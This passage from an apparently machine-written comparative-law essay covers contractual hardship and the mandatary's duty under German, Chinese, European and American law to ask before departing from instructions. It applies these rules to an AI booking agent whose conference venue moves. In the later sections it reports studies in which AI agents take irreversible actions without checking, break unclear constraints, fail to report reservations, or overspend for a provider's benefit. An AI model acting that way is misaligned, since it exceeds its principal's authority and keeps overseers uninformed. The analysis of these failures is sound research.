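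Ending a contract requires less forecasting than rewriting it, but the judge still has to know something about the market. If the supplier owns the only pipes to the housing estate, termination could leave the tenants without heat or the customer paying whatever the supplier asks. Article 1467 is a good way to make up for what the judge doesn't know, because the customer, who knows what it can afford and what alternatives it has, proposes the new terms. But the judge still needs the supplier's figures to decide whether the offer is fair.

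### Windfalls at the threshold

Termination can also give one side an undeserved gain. Suppose courts end a contract once costs have doubled, which for the heat supplier means a cost of 160 euros a unit. At 159 euros, the supplier must deliver and loses 59 euros on each unit. At 161 euros, the contract ends and the supplier loses nothing, so a 2-euro rise in its costs leaves it 59 euros a unit better off at the customer's expense.

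Adaptation reduces this jump but does not automatically remove it. If the court splits the increase equally, a cost of 161 euros gives a price of 140.50 and a loss of 20.50, which is still far better for the supplier than losing 59. To remove the jump, the court would have to leave the first 80 euros of the increase with the supplier and divide only the rest. Schmidt suggests a similar approach for rents, in which tenants would still bear the part of their loss that they would have borne in an ordinary downturn.

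But this method gives the supplier little relief. If the cost rose to 180 euros, the price would rise only to 110, and the supplier would lose 70 euros a unit instead of 80. A court therefore has to choose between a sudden jump at the threshold and relief that may be too small to save the business. The French administrative courts accept something close to the second for public contracts, where the contractor bears every cost up to the limit price. But they can set that limit well below a doubling of costs, which makes the relief more useful.

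### Bargaining with the remedy in mind

The parties will usually negotiate based on what they expect a court to do. If both expect the judge to enforce the heat contract, the customer has no financial reason to pay more than 100 euros, unless it fears that the supplier will go bankrupt. If both expect an equal split, they should settle at about 150. If both expect termination, the price will be about 180, because the supplier will not deliver for less and the customer can buy elsewhere for that amount. The expected remedy can therefore change the price by 80 euros even if the case never reaches a judge.

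A fixed rule makes such a settlement easier. Under the Dresden approach, a landlord and tenant could work out the rent for a closed month in a few minutes. Under the Bundesgerichtshof's approach, they first have to exchange figures on turnover, aid and insurance, and may still disagree about how to interpret them. The tenant has a reason to disclose its figures early, since it would have to prove them in court anyway.

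Under Article 1467, the customer can pay less than 180 euros by offering the lowest price a judge is likely to accept as fair. If that is 135 euros, the supplier has little hope of getting more, because a judge who accepts the offer will refuse to terminate the contract. If the supplier drops its claim instead, the price goes back to 100 euros.

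## Agents who depart from instructions: the rule in the law of mandate

A mandate is the civil-law contract by which one person, the mandatary, handles the affairs of another, the principal, on instructions. The mandatary has to look after the principal's interests, whereas a landlord and a tenant who argue over the rent for a closed shop each look after their own. Circumstances can change during a mandate too, and following the instructions may then harm the principal.

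The German rule is in section 665 of the civil code. A mandate in the strict sense is unpaid, but section 675 extends the rule to paid contracts for managing someone else's affairs. The rule therefore covers lawyers, tax advisers and, subject to many special provisions, banks.

### The two steps of section 665

The mandatary may depart from instructions if it may assume that the principal "would approve of such deviation if they were aware of the factual situation". It must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay "entails danger" (quotations are from the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation).

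Suppose the heat supplier described earlier tells a broker to buy enough gas for the winter and to spend no more than 400,000 euros. A war then closes the pipeline, and the same amount of gas costs 550,000 euros.

The first question is what the supplier would want. The broker has some reason to think the supplier would pay more, because it still has to heat the housing estate. But the supplier may have gas in storage, or may be about to end its contract with the customer. The test is what the broker may assume in the circumstances, so a reasonable mistake should not count against the broker. A purchase does not meet this test merely by being a good idea, since a principal may be more cautious than its broker.

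The second step is to tell the supplier and wait for its answer, even if the broker is confident of what it will be. The broker could be wrong about the supplier's plans, and a telephone call is an easy way to find out. The supplier's actual decision then replaces any assumption about what it would want, so the first step matters most when the broker cannot ask.

If the supplier refuses to pay more, the limit of 400,000 euros still applies. An unpaid mandatary that disagrees may resign at any time under section 671, but it must normally give the principal time to make other arrangements.

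Section 665 sets no deadline for the principal's answer and does not treat silence as approval. Elsewhere the code gives silence that effect only under strict conditions. Under section 675g, for example, a bank may treat a customer's silence as consent to new contract terms only if the two agreed on this beforehand, the bank proposed the change at least two months ahead, and it explained what silence would mean. A broker that hears nothing for a day should therefore keep trying to reach the supplier until waiting becomes dangerous.

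### When the mandatary may act first

The exception for danger removes only the second step, so the broker may act before it has an answer but must still have reason to think that the supplier would approve. Even in an emergency, the broker may not override a refusal it has already received.

The code does not define danger. The risk that another buyer will take the last available gas overnight would probably qualify, but a small price rise while the supplier's manager is in a meeting hardly would. Section 672 uses the same words for a mandate that ends when the principal dies. If delay entails danger, the mandatary must carry on until the heir can make other arrangements. By analogy, a broker that has to act before reaching the supplier should do what cannot wait and leave later decisions to the supplier. Section 666 also requires it to provide the necessary reports, so it must still explain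 its actions afterwards.

Article 922 of the Chinese Civil Code requires the agent to follow the principal's instructions and to obtain the principal's agreement to any change. In an emergency where that agreement is difficult to obtain, the agent must handle the matter properly and promptly inform the principal afterwards. This exception expressly requires both urgency and difficulty in reaching the principal. The German rule requires the second implicitly, because consulting a principal who can be reached at once causes no dangerous delay.

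The two rules also differ in what the agent must do during the emergency. Section 665 entitles the mandatary to depart from instructions, while under Article 922 the agent "shall properly handle" the matter. A Chinese agent that does nothing while the principal's goods rot may therefore be in breach of contract. A German mandatary might also be liable for doing nothing, but only under its general duty of care.

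The mandate rules in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, the European model rules of 2009, begin instead with a duty to ask. An agent must request a direction when it learns something that calls for a decision by the principal. If it has to act before it can get one, or if the principal has had the chance to give one and has failed to do so, the agent may follow the preferences the principal could reasonably be expected to have. An unresponsive principal therefore cannot hold up the work indefinitely, a practical problem that section 665 leaves open. But a principal who misses a message may find that the agent has made an expensive decision for it.

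### Instructions with two readings

The broker's instructions also contain a conflict that nobody could see when the supplier gave them. The broker must buy enough gas for the winter but spend no more than 400,000 euros, which at the new price buys only about 73 per cent of that gas. The broker could exceed the limit to buy the full quantity, or stay within it and buy too little.

American law deals with such conflicts through the agent's authority. Under section 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, an agent with no reason to see that an instruction is ambiguous may act on a reasonable reading of it, even if the principal meant something else. An agent who should have seen the ambiguity has authority only for what the principal actually meant, except in an emergency.

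The gas broker would fall into the second group, because the new price makes the conflict obvious. Under American law the broker may guess, but it bears the risk of guessing wrongly, which it can avoid by asking. German law leads to much the same result more directly, because buying above the limit departs from an instruction and the broker must ask before doing so.

### The tax adviser who withdrew an objection

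The Bundesgerichtshof's *Steuerberaterhaftung* (2014) shows that section 665 leaves professionals little room to depart from instructions merely because they are confident they know better. A tax adviser had lodged an objection to a tax assessment on a client's instructions, and the objection was later withdrawn without the client's approval. In the liability case that followed, the court held on 25 September 2014 that an adviser may not withdraw such an objection on its own initiative, and it dismissed the defendant's appeal.

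In the same judgment, the court held that tax advisers need not consult the annual reports of the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, unless they have a particular reason to. An adviser may therefore miss some legal developments without being at fault. But giving up an objection is a decision about the client's own position, and the client had already decided to object.

The two steps explain the result. An adviser who thinks an objection is hopeless may believe the client would want to drop it. Even if that belief is reasonable, the adviser can write to the client and wait for a reply, because a pending objection seldom causes harm within a few days. But withdrawing it may leave the client with no way to challenge the assessment.

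A lawyer must also respect the client's decision on whether to settle. According to the Bundesgerichtshof's *IX ZR 209/21* (2023), a lawyer must explain the advantages and disadvantages of a settlement so that the client can decide responsibly whether to accept it. The lawyer may omit the explanation only if the client already understands them, and must prove that this is so. A mandatary therefore does not satisfy the duty to ask by obtaining consent from someone who does not understand the consequences.

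### What departing without asking costs

A mandatary that departs from instructions without permission may be liable for the consequences. This rule is clearest in Austrian commercial law, for agents who buy or sell in their own name on a client's account. Under the provision in JUSLINE's *§ 385 UGB Weisungen des Kommittenten*, such an agent must compensate the client for any loss, and the client need not accept the deal as its own. The provision then repeats the two steps of section 665 almost word for word.

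The principal's right to refuse the deal can hurt the agent more than a claim for damages. If the gas broker spends 550,000 euros without asking and the supplier refuses the purchase, the broker has to resell the gas and loses 100,000 euros if the price has fallen to 450,000. Section 670 of the German Civil Code can put a mandatary in a similar position, because it makes the principal reimburse only expenses that the mandatary could reasonably consider necessary.

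Other rules limit the agent's loss to the amount overspent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the American position with an agent who may spend up to 100 dollars on sending a document and spends 150. If the extra spending was outside the agent's authority, the agent has to pay the 50 dollars. China has a comparable rule in Article 955 for agents who trade in their own name. A client is bound by a purchase above its price limit if the agent makes up the difference. The gas broker would then pay 150,000 euros itself, and the supplier would take the gas for 400,000.

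This is a sensible compromise when the instruction concerns only the price, because the client gets what it asked for at the price it set. It does not work for the tax adviser's withdrawal, where there was no price difference to make up.

If the principal would have agreed to the departure, its claim for damages is weaker, because the failure to ask may have caused no loss. But relying on this is riskier for the mandatary than asking first, because the mandatary would have to persuade a court, after the fact and against the principal's own account, that the principal would have agreed.

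### Carrying on with instructions that are out of date

Following instructions exactly is often not the safest course for a mandatary, although this depends heavily on what the mandatary has undertaken to do.

In a case the Bundesgerichtshof (2015) decided on 16 June 2015, a bank transferred 5,000 euros from a customer's account to a man who had billed the customer for arranging a construction order, although the bank and the customer had already agreed to stop the transfer. Customers normally cannot revoke a transfer order once their bank has received it, but section 675p lets the two sides agree to stop it, so the order was no longer in force when the bank carried it out.

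The bank sued the man for the money and won. The court held that the bank could recover an unauthorised payment from the recipient even if he did not know it was unauthorised. The bank could not have charged the payment to its customer, because section 675u denies a bank any reimbursement for an unauthorised payment and requires it to restore the customer's account. If the recipient had been insolvent, the bank would have lost the 5,000 euros.

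Here the customer had expressly cancelled the instruction. A bank usually has no duty to find out whether a valid order still makes sense. The complaints report in *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019*, from the association of German cooperative banks (BVR), describes a customer who wanted a refund after the recipient of a transfer would not return the money. The ombudsman rejected the complaint because the customer had authorised the transfer and so given the bank a binding instruction.

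In *Keine Warnpflicht der Bank bei Bargeldabhebung nach möglichem Enkeltrick gegenüber betagtem Kunden* (2024), the OLG Nürnberg considered whether a bank should have warned an elderly customer who withdrew large sums in cash, possibly because of a fraudster posing as a relative. It held that good faith requires a bank to check with the customer first only when suspicion is massive and objectively evident. Large withdrawals by an elderly person do not meet that test.

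This is harsh on the customer, but it fits the service that banks provide. Section 675s normally requires a transfer to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day, and section 675o forbids the bank to refuse an authorised order that meets the agreed conditions. A bank that questioned every unusual payment could hardly keep to those rules.

A lawyer has undertaken to look after the client's case, so the duty to speak up goes much further. According to a summary by the Rechtsanwaltskammer Freiburg, a regional bar association, the Bundesgerichtshof held on 16 September 2021 that a lawyer's duty to advise on a lawsuit's prospects does not end when the lawyer files the suit, and that it applies again if the law or the facts change during the proceedings. A lawyer who keeps pursuing a claim that has become hopeless cannot rely only on the client's original instruction. IWW,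 a publisher for professional advisers, reports that the court set aside a judgment dismissing the damages claim against the lawyer and sent part of the case back for a new decision.

According to a line of Austrian Supreme Court decisions collected by JUSLINE, a lawyer is not responsible for the client's decisions unless they result from missing or wrong advice. A mandatary who reports the change and then follows a client decision they consider foolish is therefore in a much better position than one who follows the same instruction without reporting the change.

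### Mandate and hardship compared

| | Hardship | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss is at stake | Mainly the disadvantaged party's own | Mainly the principal's |
| Who decides on the change | Both parties by agreement or, under many systems, a court | The principal |
| What silence means | The disadvantaged party may go to court, and in Germany may claim damages | No approval under section 665; under the European model rules, the agent may act on the principal's likely wishes |
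| When a party may act first | Hardly ever; it must normally keep performing | When waiting is dangerous and the principal would probably approve |

The most important difference between hardship and mandate is who decides. In hardship, neither party can change the contract alone, so many systems let a judge decide if they disagree. Under section 593 of the German code, on farm leases, either party may demand an amendment if lasting changes leave the two sides' obligations grossly out of proportion, and if the other refuses, the agricultural court decides. In a mandate, the principal's refusal is final. A court may later rule on whether the broker was entitled to buy the gas, but the broker cannot ask it to approve the purchase in the supplier's place.

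Silence has a different effect for the same reason. The landowner in the German land-swap case had a duty to cooperate in adapting the contract, so ignoring the city's request put him in default, whereas a principal who ignores a broker's question mostly harms its own interests.

The heat supplier normally has to keep delivering at a loss while it negotiates with its customer, whereas a mandatary facing an urgent loss may act without waiting. If the supplier stopped, it would be protecting its own money at its customer's expense, and it could claim an emergency just to escape a bad bargain. A mandatary that acts to save the principal's money usually has less reason to exaggerate. But a broker that earns a commission only when it buys has a reason to call a purchase urgent, so a court should examine its claim more closely.

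Both sets of rules can apply to the same contract. Suppose the gas broker works for a fixed fee, and the war makes its search for gas many times more expensive. If the broker wants a higher fee, it has to meet the conditions for hardship in section 313, because it is asking for relief from its own loss. If it wants to spend more than 400,000 euros on the gas, it has to ask the supplier under section 665.

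## An AI agent whose instructions no longer fit

A human broker can call the principal when a price rises. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email and booking sites. It can face the same problem while the person it works for is asleep.

Suppose a company is sending 20 people to a conference. It tells an AI agent to book 20 rooms for two nights within walking distance of the Congress Hall, for at most 150 euros per room per night. The agent finds a hotel there at 140 euros. Before the agent books, the organisers announce by email that the conference has moved to the trade fair grounds on the other side of the city, where hotels charge 180 euros.

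The agent could still follow the instructions as written. Doing so is no harder than before but no longer serves its purpose, as with the building land on which the authorities prohibit building. The agent has five broad options.

| Response | What the agent does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Obey literally | Books near the Congress Hall at 140 euros | 20 people have rooms in the wrong place |
| Stop | Books nothing | The rooms near the new venue sell out |
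| Adapt silently | Books near the fair grounds at 180 euros | The company pays more than it allowed, without knowing |
| Ask first | Reports the move and waits for an answer | The answer comes too late |
| Take a reversible step and report it | Reserves rooms near the fair grounds with free cancellation and tells the company | The company overlooks the message and the cancellation deadline passes |

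Following the instructions literally is hard to defend, because the agent has news that the company may not have. Stopping is little better unless the agent reports that it has stopped. If the agent changes the booking without telling the company, it may get the right rooms, but they cost 7,200 euros against a limit of 6,000, and the company finds out when it receives the bill.

That leaves asking first or taking a reversible step. A reservation at 180 euros also exceeds the price limit, so the agent cannot assume it has permission. But if cancellation is free and the agent reports the reservation in time to cancel, the company still decides whether to spend the money.

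### Reasons to ask and reasons to adapt

The agent should ask mainly because the money and the decision belong to the company. The company set a limit of 150 euros, and even if the agent correctly guesses that the company would raise it, the agent still does not have the company's consent. The same principle applies to human mandataries under section 665 of the German civil code.

The company may also have preferences the agent doesn't know about. Its travel policy may forbid rooms above 150 euros, it may have planned a dinner near the Congress Hall, or it may no longer want to attend. Some wrong guesses are also expensive to undo. If the agent books at a non-refundable rate and the company decides not to attend, the company loses the full 7,200 euros.

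However, when rooms are selling quickly, they may be gone before the principal answers. An agent that asks about every detail also leaves the principal doing much of the work. Someone who receives thirty questions a day may start to approve requests without reading them. Such consent is worth little because it is uninformed, which is also why a German lawyer must explain a settlement before the client accepts it.

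An agent could avoid many questions by predicting the user's answers. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents, includes both asking and predicting among its six principles. Under these principles, an agent should confirm the user's goal and constraints "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome", but it should also learn the user's preferences so that it interrupts the task only when strictly necessary. An agent can do both only if its predictions are good enough to remove the uncertainty.

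### How well a model can guess the missing term

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports a test of a related skill. Arbel and Hoffman hid a term that the parties had negotiated in real, signed contracts, typically one that provided for a particular event. They then described such an event and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time. Large language models, which saw only the rest of the contract, were right 88 per cent of the time.

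The models predicted the hidden term almost perfectly when it was commercially normal, but were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The wording did have an effect, because the predictions shifted when they rewrote individual terms. Still, a model seems much better at predicting what most parties would want than at recognising when particular parties wanted something else.

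These accuracy figures are for contracts, not users' instructions. A contract gives a model far more text than a request for 20 hotel rooms. The parties had also thought about the hidden terms and agreed on them, whereas the company never considered what it would want if the conference moved. Accuracy could therefore be much lower for instructions, though it could be higher if the agent has access to years of the company's travel bookings.

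### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is for the agent to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose asking costs the company 60 euros, mostly for a manager's time. A wrong guess costs 7,200 euros at a non-refundable rate, but 200 euros in staff time if cancellation is free. For illustration only, the table uses the error rates from the contract experiment, which were 12 per cent overall and 40 per cent for unusual terms.

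| Euros (all costs invented) | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss at 12% error | Expected loss at 40% error | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable rooms | 7,200 | 864 | 2,880 | 60 |
| Rooms with free cancellation | 200 | 24 | 80 | 60 |

For the non-refundable rooms, the agent should ask at either error rate. Guessing would be justified only if its chance of being wrong were below about 0.8 per cent (60 divided by 7,200). With free cancellation, that threshold rises to 30 per cent, so the agent should guess if the company is typical and ask if it is unusual. However, the agent may not be able to tell which kind of company it is working for.

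Delay can make asking more expensive than acting at once. Suppose nobody can answer until morning, and there is a one-in-four chance that the rooms near the fair grounds sell out overnight, which would cost the company 4,000 euros in taxis and more expensive rooms. Asking first then costs 1,060 euros on average, compared with an expected loss of 864 euros from booking the non-refundable rooms immediately. If the agent instead reserves cancellable rooms and reports what it has done, the expected loss is only 24 euros, plus the time the company needs to read the report. The agent should therefore look for a reversible step before it weighs guessing against waiting.

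The rule has a serious weakness, because it treats the need for consent as just another factor to weigh. On these figures, an agent that was 99.5 per cent certain could spend 7,200 euros against an express limit without asking. Section 665 would not allow that unless delay posed a danger, and the company would probably object too. The calculation is more useful for deciding which permissions to give in advance. The company could, for example, let the agent exceed the price limit by up to 25 per cent if cancellation is free. Reserving the rooms at 180 euros would then be within the agent's instructions, much as applying an agreed price index is within the terms of a supply contract.

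### Acting on the record in view

In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, the researchers reject this kind of weighing. Under their look-or-ask standard, an agent may act only if it has dealt with every claim on which the action rests, however unlikely a mistake may be. It can do so in three ways:

- it has seen evidence that the claim is true
- it has put the open question to the user, who has settled it or authorised the action anyway
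- it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In support, Zhao and colleagues cite the Restatement of Agency's comment on instructions that can be read in conflicting ways. The same comment applied to the gas broker.

They tested the standard with 16 kinds of request, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening records and a tool for one irreversible action. The researchers varied what the search returned. If it returned two matching records, such as two reservations under that name, an agent that acted without asking violated the standard. They ran 36 earlier agents and then three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

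| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted (% of runs) | Newest models that acted (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 |

The earlier agents often acted even though the search result gave a count of two matches. Most could report that count when the researchers asked for it separately, so they had not failed to read it. Whenever the count included a second record, the newest models opened that record and never went on to act. But they nearly always acted when nothing indicated that a second record existed.

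That last result reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record exists or two, it cannot act less often in the second case before it asks. It could ask every time, but then it would also interrupt users who have only one reservation. An instruction to be careful has the same limitation. Adding a line to the prompt that restricted agents to what the user's words authorised reduced how often they acted from 54 to 9 per cent when the search counted a second match, but it also made them act less often when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

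In the hotel booking example, a rule about asking helps only if the agent finds out that the conference has moved. If the organisers announce the move only on their website, the agent has to check the website before it pays.

Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a reversible action. Some agents that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. This is a problem for the fifth response in the hotel case, because a free cancellation period protects the company only if it hears about the reservation. The researchers did not run this test on the newest models.

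### Stated assumptions and useless questions

The wording of a request can make an agent more careful. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or close something, and the record contained a fact that made this questionable. For example, the account a user wanted to deactivate might still have a project assigned to it. On average, 27 of the earlier agents acted in 67 per cent of runs when the user did not mention projects, but in only 28 per cent when the user wrongly claimed that the account had none, apparently because the claim gave them something to check against the record.

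Stating an assumption did not always help. When users added that there was only one matching reservation, the rate at which 18 earlier agents acted on the one they saw rose from 65 to 78 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check claims about the record they are looking at but accept claims about other records without checking.

This gives the company some reason to explain in its instructions that it wants rooms near the Congress Hall because the conference is there. German courts have to work out afterwards which assumptions formed the basis of a contract, but a principal can state its assumptions in the instructions in one sentence. Nobody has yet measured how much this helps when the facts change later.

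Asking also helps only if the answer can settle the matter. In a simulated online shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. Two of the newest models made 14 changes to accounts after raising a doubt. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that identified the right account. An agent that asks the company "Shall I go ahead with the booking?" could make a similar mistake, because a yes might come from someone who does not know that the conference has moved.

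### Unclear limits and few questions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions that are unclear or incomplete. The researchers wrote a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks and six versions that obscured or omitted the goal, the context or the constraints. They tested five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, in 20,160 runs.

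When instructions were incomplete, agents in three of the four harnesses (the software around the model) asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6 per cent. The rates differed more between harnesses than between models, so a company that wants an agent to check back should consider the harness as well as the model.

The results also depended on what was missing from the instructions. The table shows averages across all models and harnesses. The last column shows the estimated increase in the success rate if every agent that asked had then performed as well as it did with complete instructions.

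| Instructions | Completed the task (%) | Respected the constraints (%) | Did both (%) | Estimated gain from answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a practical reason to ask. An agent with an unclear limit can finish the task without asking, and Huang and colleagues found that such agents rarely asked. It is hard to blame an agent for breaking an unstated rule, but the results for unclear limits are more worrying because the agents had some indication that a limit existed and still violated it in more than half of the runs.

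In the hotel case, the agent knows that it has to find rooms and can easily book them, but it does not know whether the 150-euro limit still applies near the fairgrounds. The results suggest that many agents would carry on anyway. But the estimated gains are uncertain, because no agent in the experiment received an answer to its question.

### Facts that change during the task

Zhao et al. and Huang et al. both tested ambiguity and hidden facts. Neither study included a change in circumstances after the agent had started work, which is the situation that hardship rules address.

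*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes a closer case, in which an agent has to book a clinic appointment. After the agent has seen a session's location, the booking system changes the location without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page gave no further information. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the page reminded it to check the location and linked to the source, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location.

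In a second task, the reimbursement limit in an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and approved the right amount in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in one case out of ten, and in nine out of ten when the approval page displayed the current policy. That improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for all the tests they ran. The samples are small and both tasks used the same simulated workplace, but the results show that a model can catch a change in one task and miss one in another.

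An agent that keeps notes for later tasks can continue to rely on a fact that is out of date. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.5 stored the directory for a recurring delivery. The destination changed without notice before the seventh task, and the agent corrected its note when it checked again during the ninth. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries.

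In other tests, the principal's side changes its mind. A task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) requires an agent to fill in purchase orders for an accountant. While it works, a new message allows a camera that an earlier rule had excluded, and the agent has to notice the message and correct the form. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) poses a similar problem in conversation, where the user's aims develop from one message to the next.

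In the clinic, insurance and purchasing tasks, the right action is clear once the agent has the current facts. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about what an agent would do in the hotel case, where it has read the email and still cannot tell what the company wants. There seems to be hardly any direct evidence on how often agents check back in that situation.

### What developers tell their models

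Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training its Claude models, tells Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Claude should consider the goal behind a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask for clarification in cases of "genuine ambiguity". Anthropic announced the document on 22 January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, where it acknowledged that Claude may not always live up to it.

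Under this guidance, booking rooms near the Congress Hall would be too literal a reading of the instructions, and ignoring the price limit would probably be too liberal. Stopping is not automatically safe either, since Anthropic regards excessive caution as a real drawback. Claude may voice concerns about a decision but should respect the user's right to make it. The law of mandate likewise treats the principal's refusal as final.

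Anthropic also tells Claude to treat instructions in emails and search results as information, not commands. If the organisers' email tells delegates to book at a partner hotel, the agent should report this to the company but need not obey. This matters whenever the person reporting a change has an interest in how the agent responds.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. This seems to favour the reversible reservation, provided the agent reports it.

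Phrases such as "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" leave the model to judge when to ask. A business can set a firmer threshold in the harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that prepares expense claims. The harness might require it to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Such a rule will sometimes produce an unnecessary question, but the business knows in advance when the agent should ask.

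### Instructions as incomplete contracts

In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the goals that people give an AI system to an incomplete contract. No contract can provide for every event, so people rely on law, custom and shared norms to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers work on AI systems that can draw on the same sources.

Riedl and Desai later connected the problem to implied authority, which covers what an agent can reasonably understand to be necessary for its task. In their example, someone sends an agent to buy groceries, including eggs, just after an outbreak of bird flu. The agent would normally have implied authority to buy eggs at the best available price, but that does not settle whether it should pay a very high price or come back without a staple food. They also mention a real shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen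 eggs, including taxes and fees.

Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that models have become good at filling gaps, at least in contracts where the parties wanted something normal. This changes the emphasis of the 2018 comparison. An agent may now be able to work out that most companies would pay 180 euros, but this does not give it permission to spend the money.

### How far the comparison with hardship holds

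An agent that reports that a conference has been moved has no loss of its own to shift, so its position is closer to a mandatary's than to the heat supplier's.

The business that provides the agent may, however, have a financial interest in what it buys. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds a product at 425 dollars but buys it for 450 because its provider has a deal with the seller. If the provider of the booking agent earned a commission on the more expensive hotel, it could use a change of venue as an excuse to exceed the limit. The agent should then ask first, even when the rule based on expected costs would let it act.

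A mandatary who overspends may have to pay the difference, but Riedl and Desai point out that software cannot face such penalties. The company in the hotel case therefore bears the extra 1,200 euros unless it can recover the money from the provider. This is another reason to give an AI agent less freedom to adapt than a human agent with the same skill.

If the company does not answer, the agent has no court to decide which hotel it should book, so it needs a default that the company has chosen in advance. The agent could cancel the reserved rooms just before the free cancellation period ends. This treats silence as a refusal and protects the company's money, but it may leave 20 people without rooms. The agent could instead keep the reservation, which protects the trip but commits the company to a price it never approved.

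The agent should ask the principal about changes much smaller than those that count as hardship, if they could affect what the principal wants. A price of 180 euros is only 20 per cent above the limit, and a court would be unlikely to call that a fundamental change in a contract. Hardship rules set a high threshold because relief takes something from the other party and may require years in court, but asking a question takes a few minutes and leaves the decision with the principal.

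Some of the procedure for hardship transfers to AI agents. Like a party requesting renegotiation under the UNIDROIT Principles, an agent should send its message promptly and give reasons. It should tell the company that the conference has moved, list the prices at both locations, and give the deadline for the company's decision.

The duty to keep performing applies only partly to the agent. Bordeaux still needed its gas, but nobody needs the rooms near the Congress Hall any more, so the agent should suspend that booking while it waits. If the company also asked it to buy train tickets to the city, and the dates have not changed, it can still buy them.
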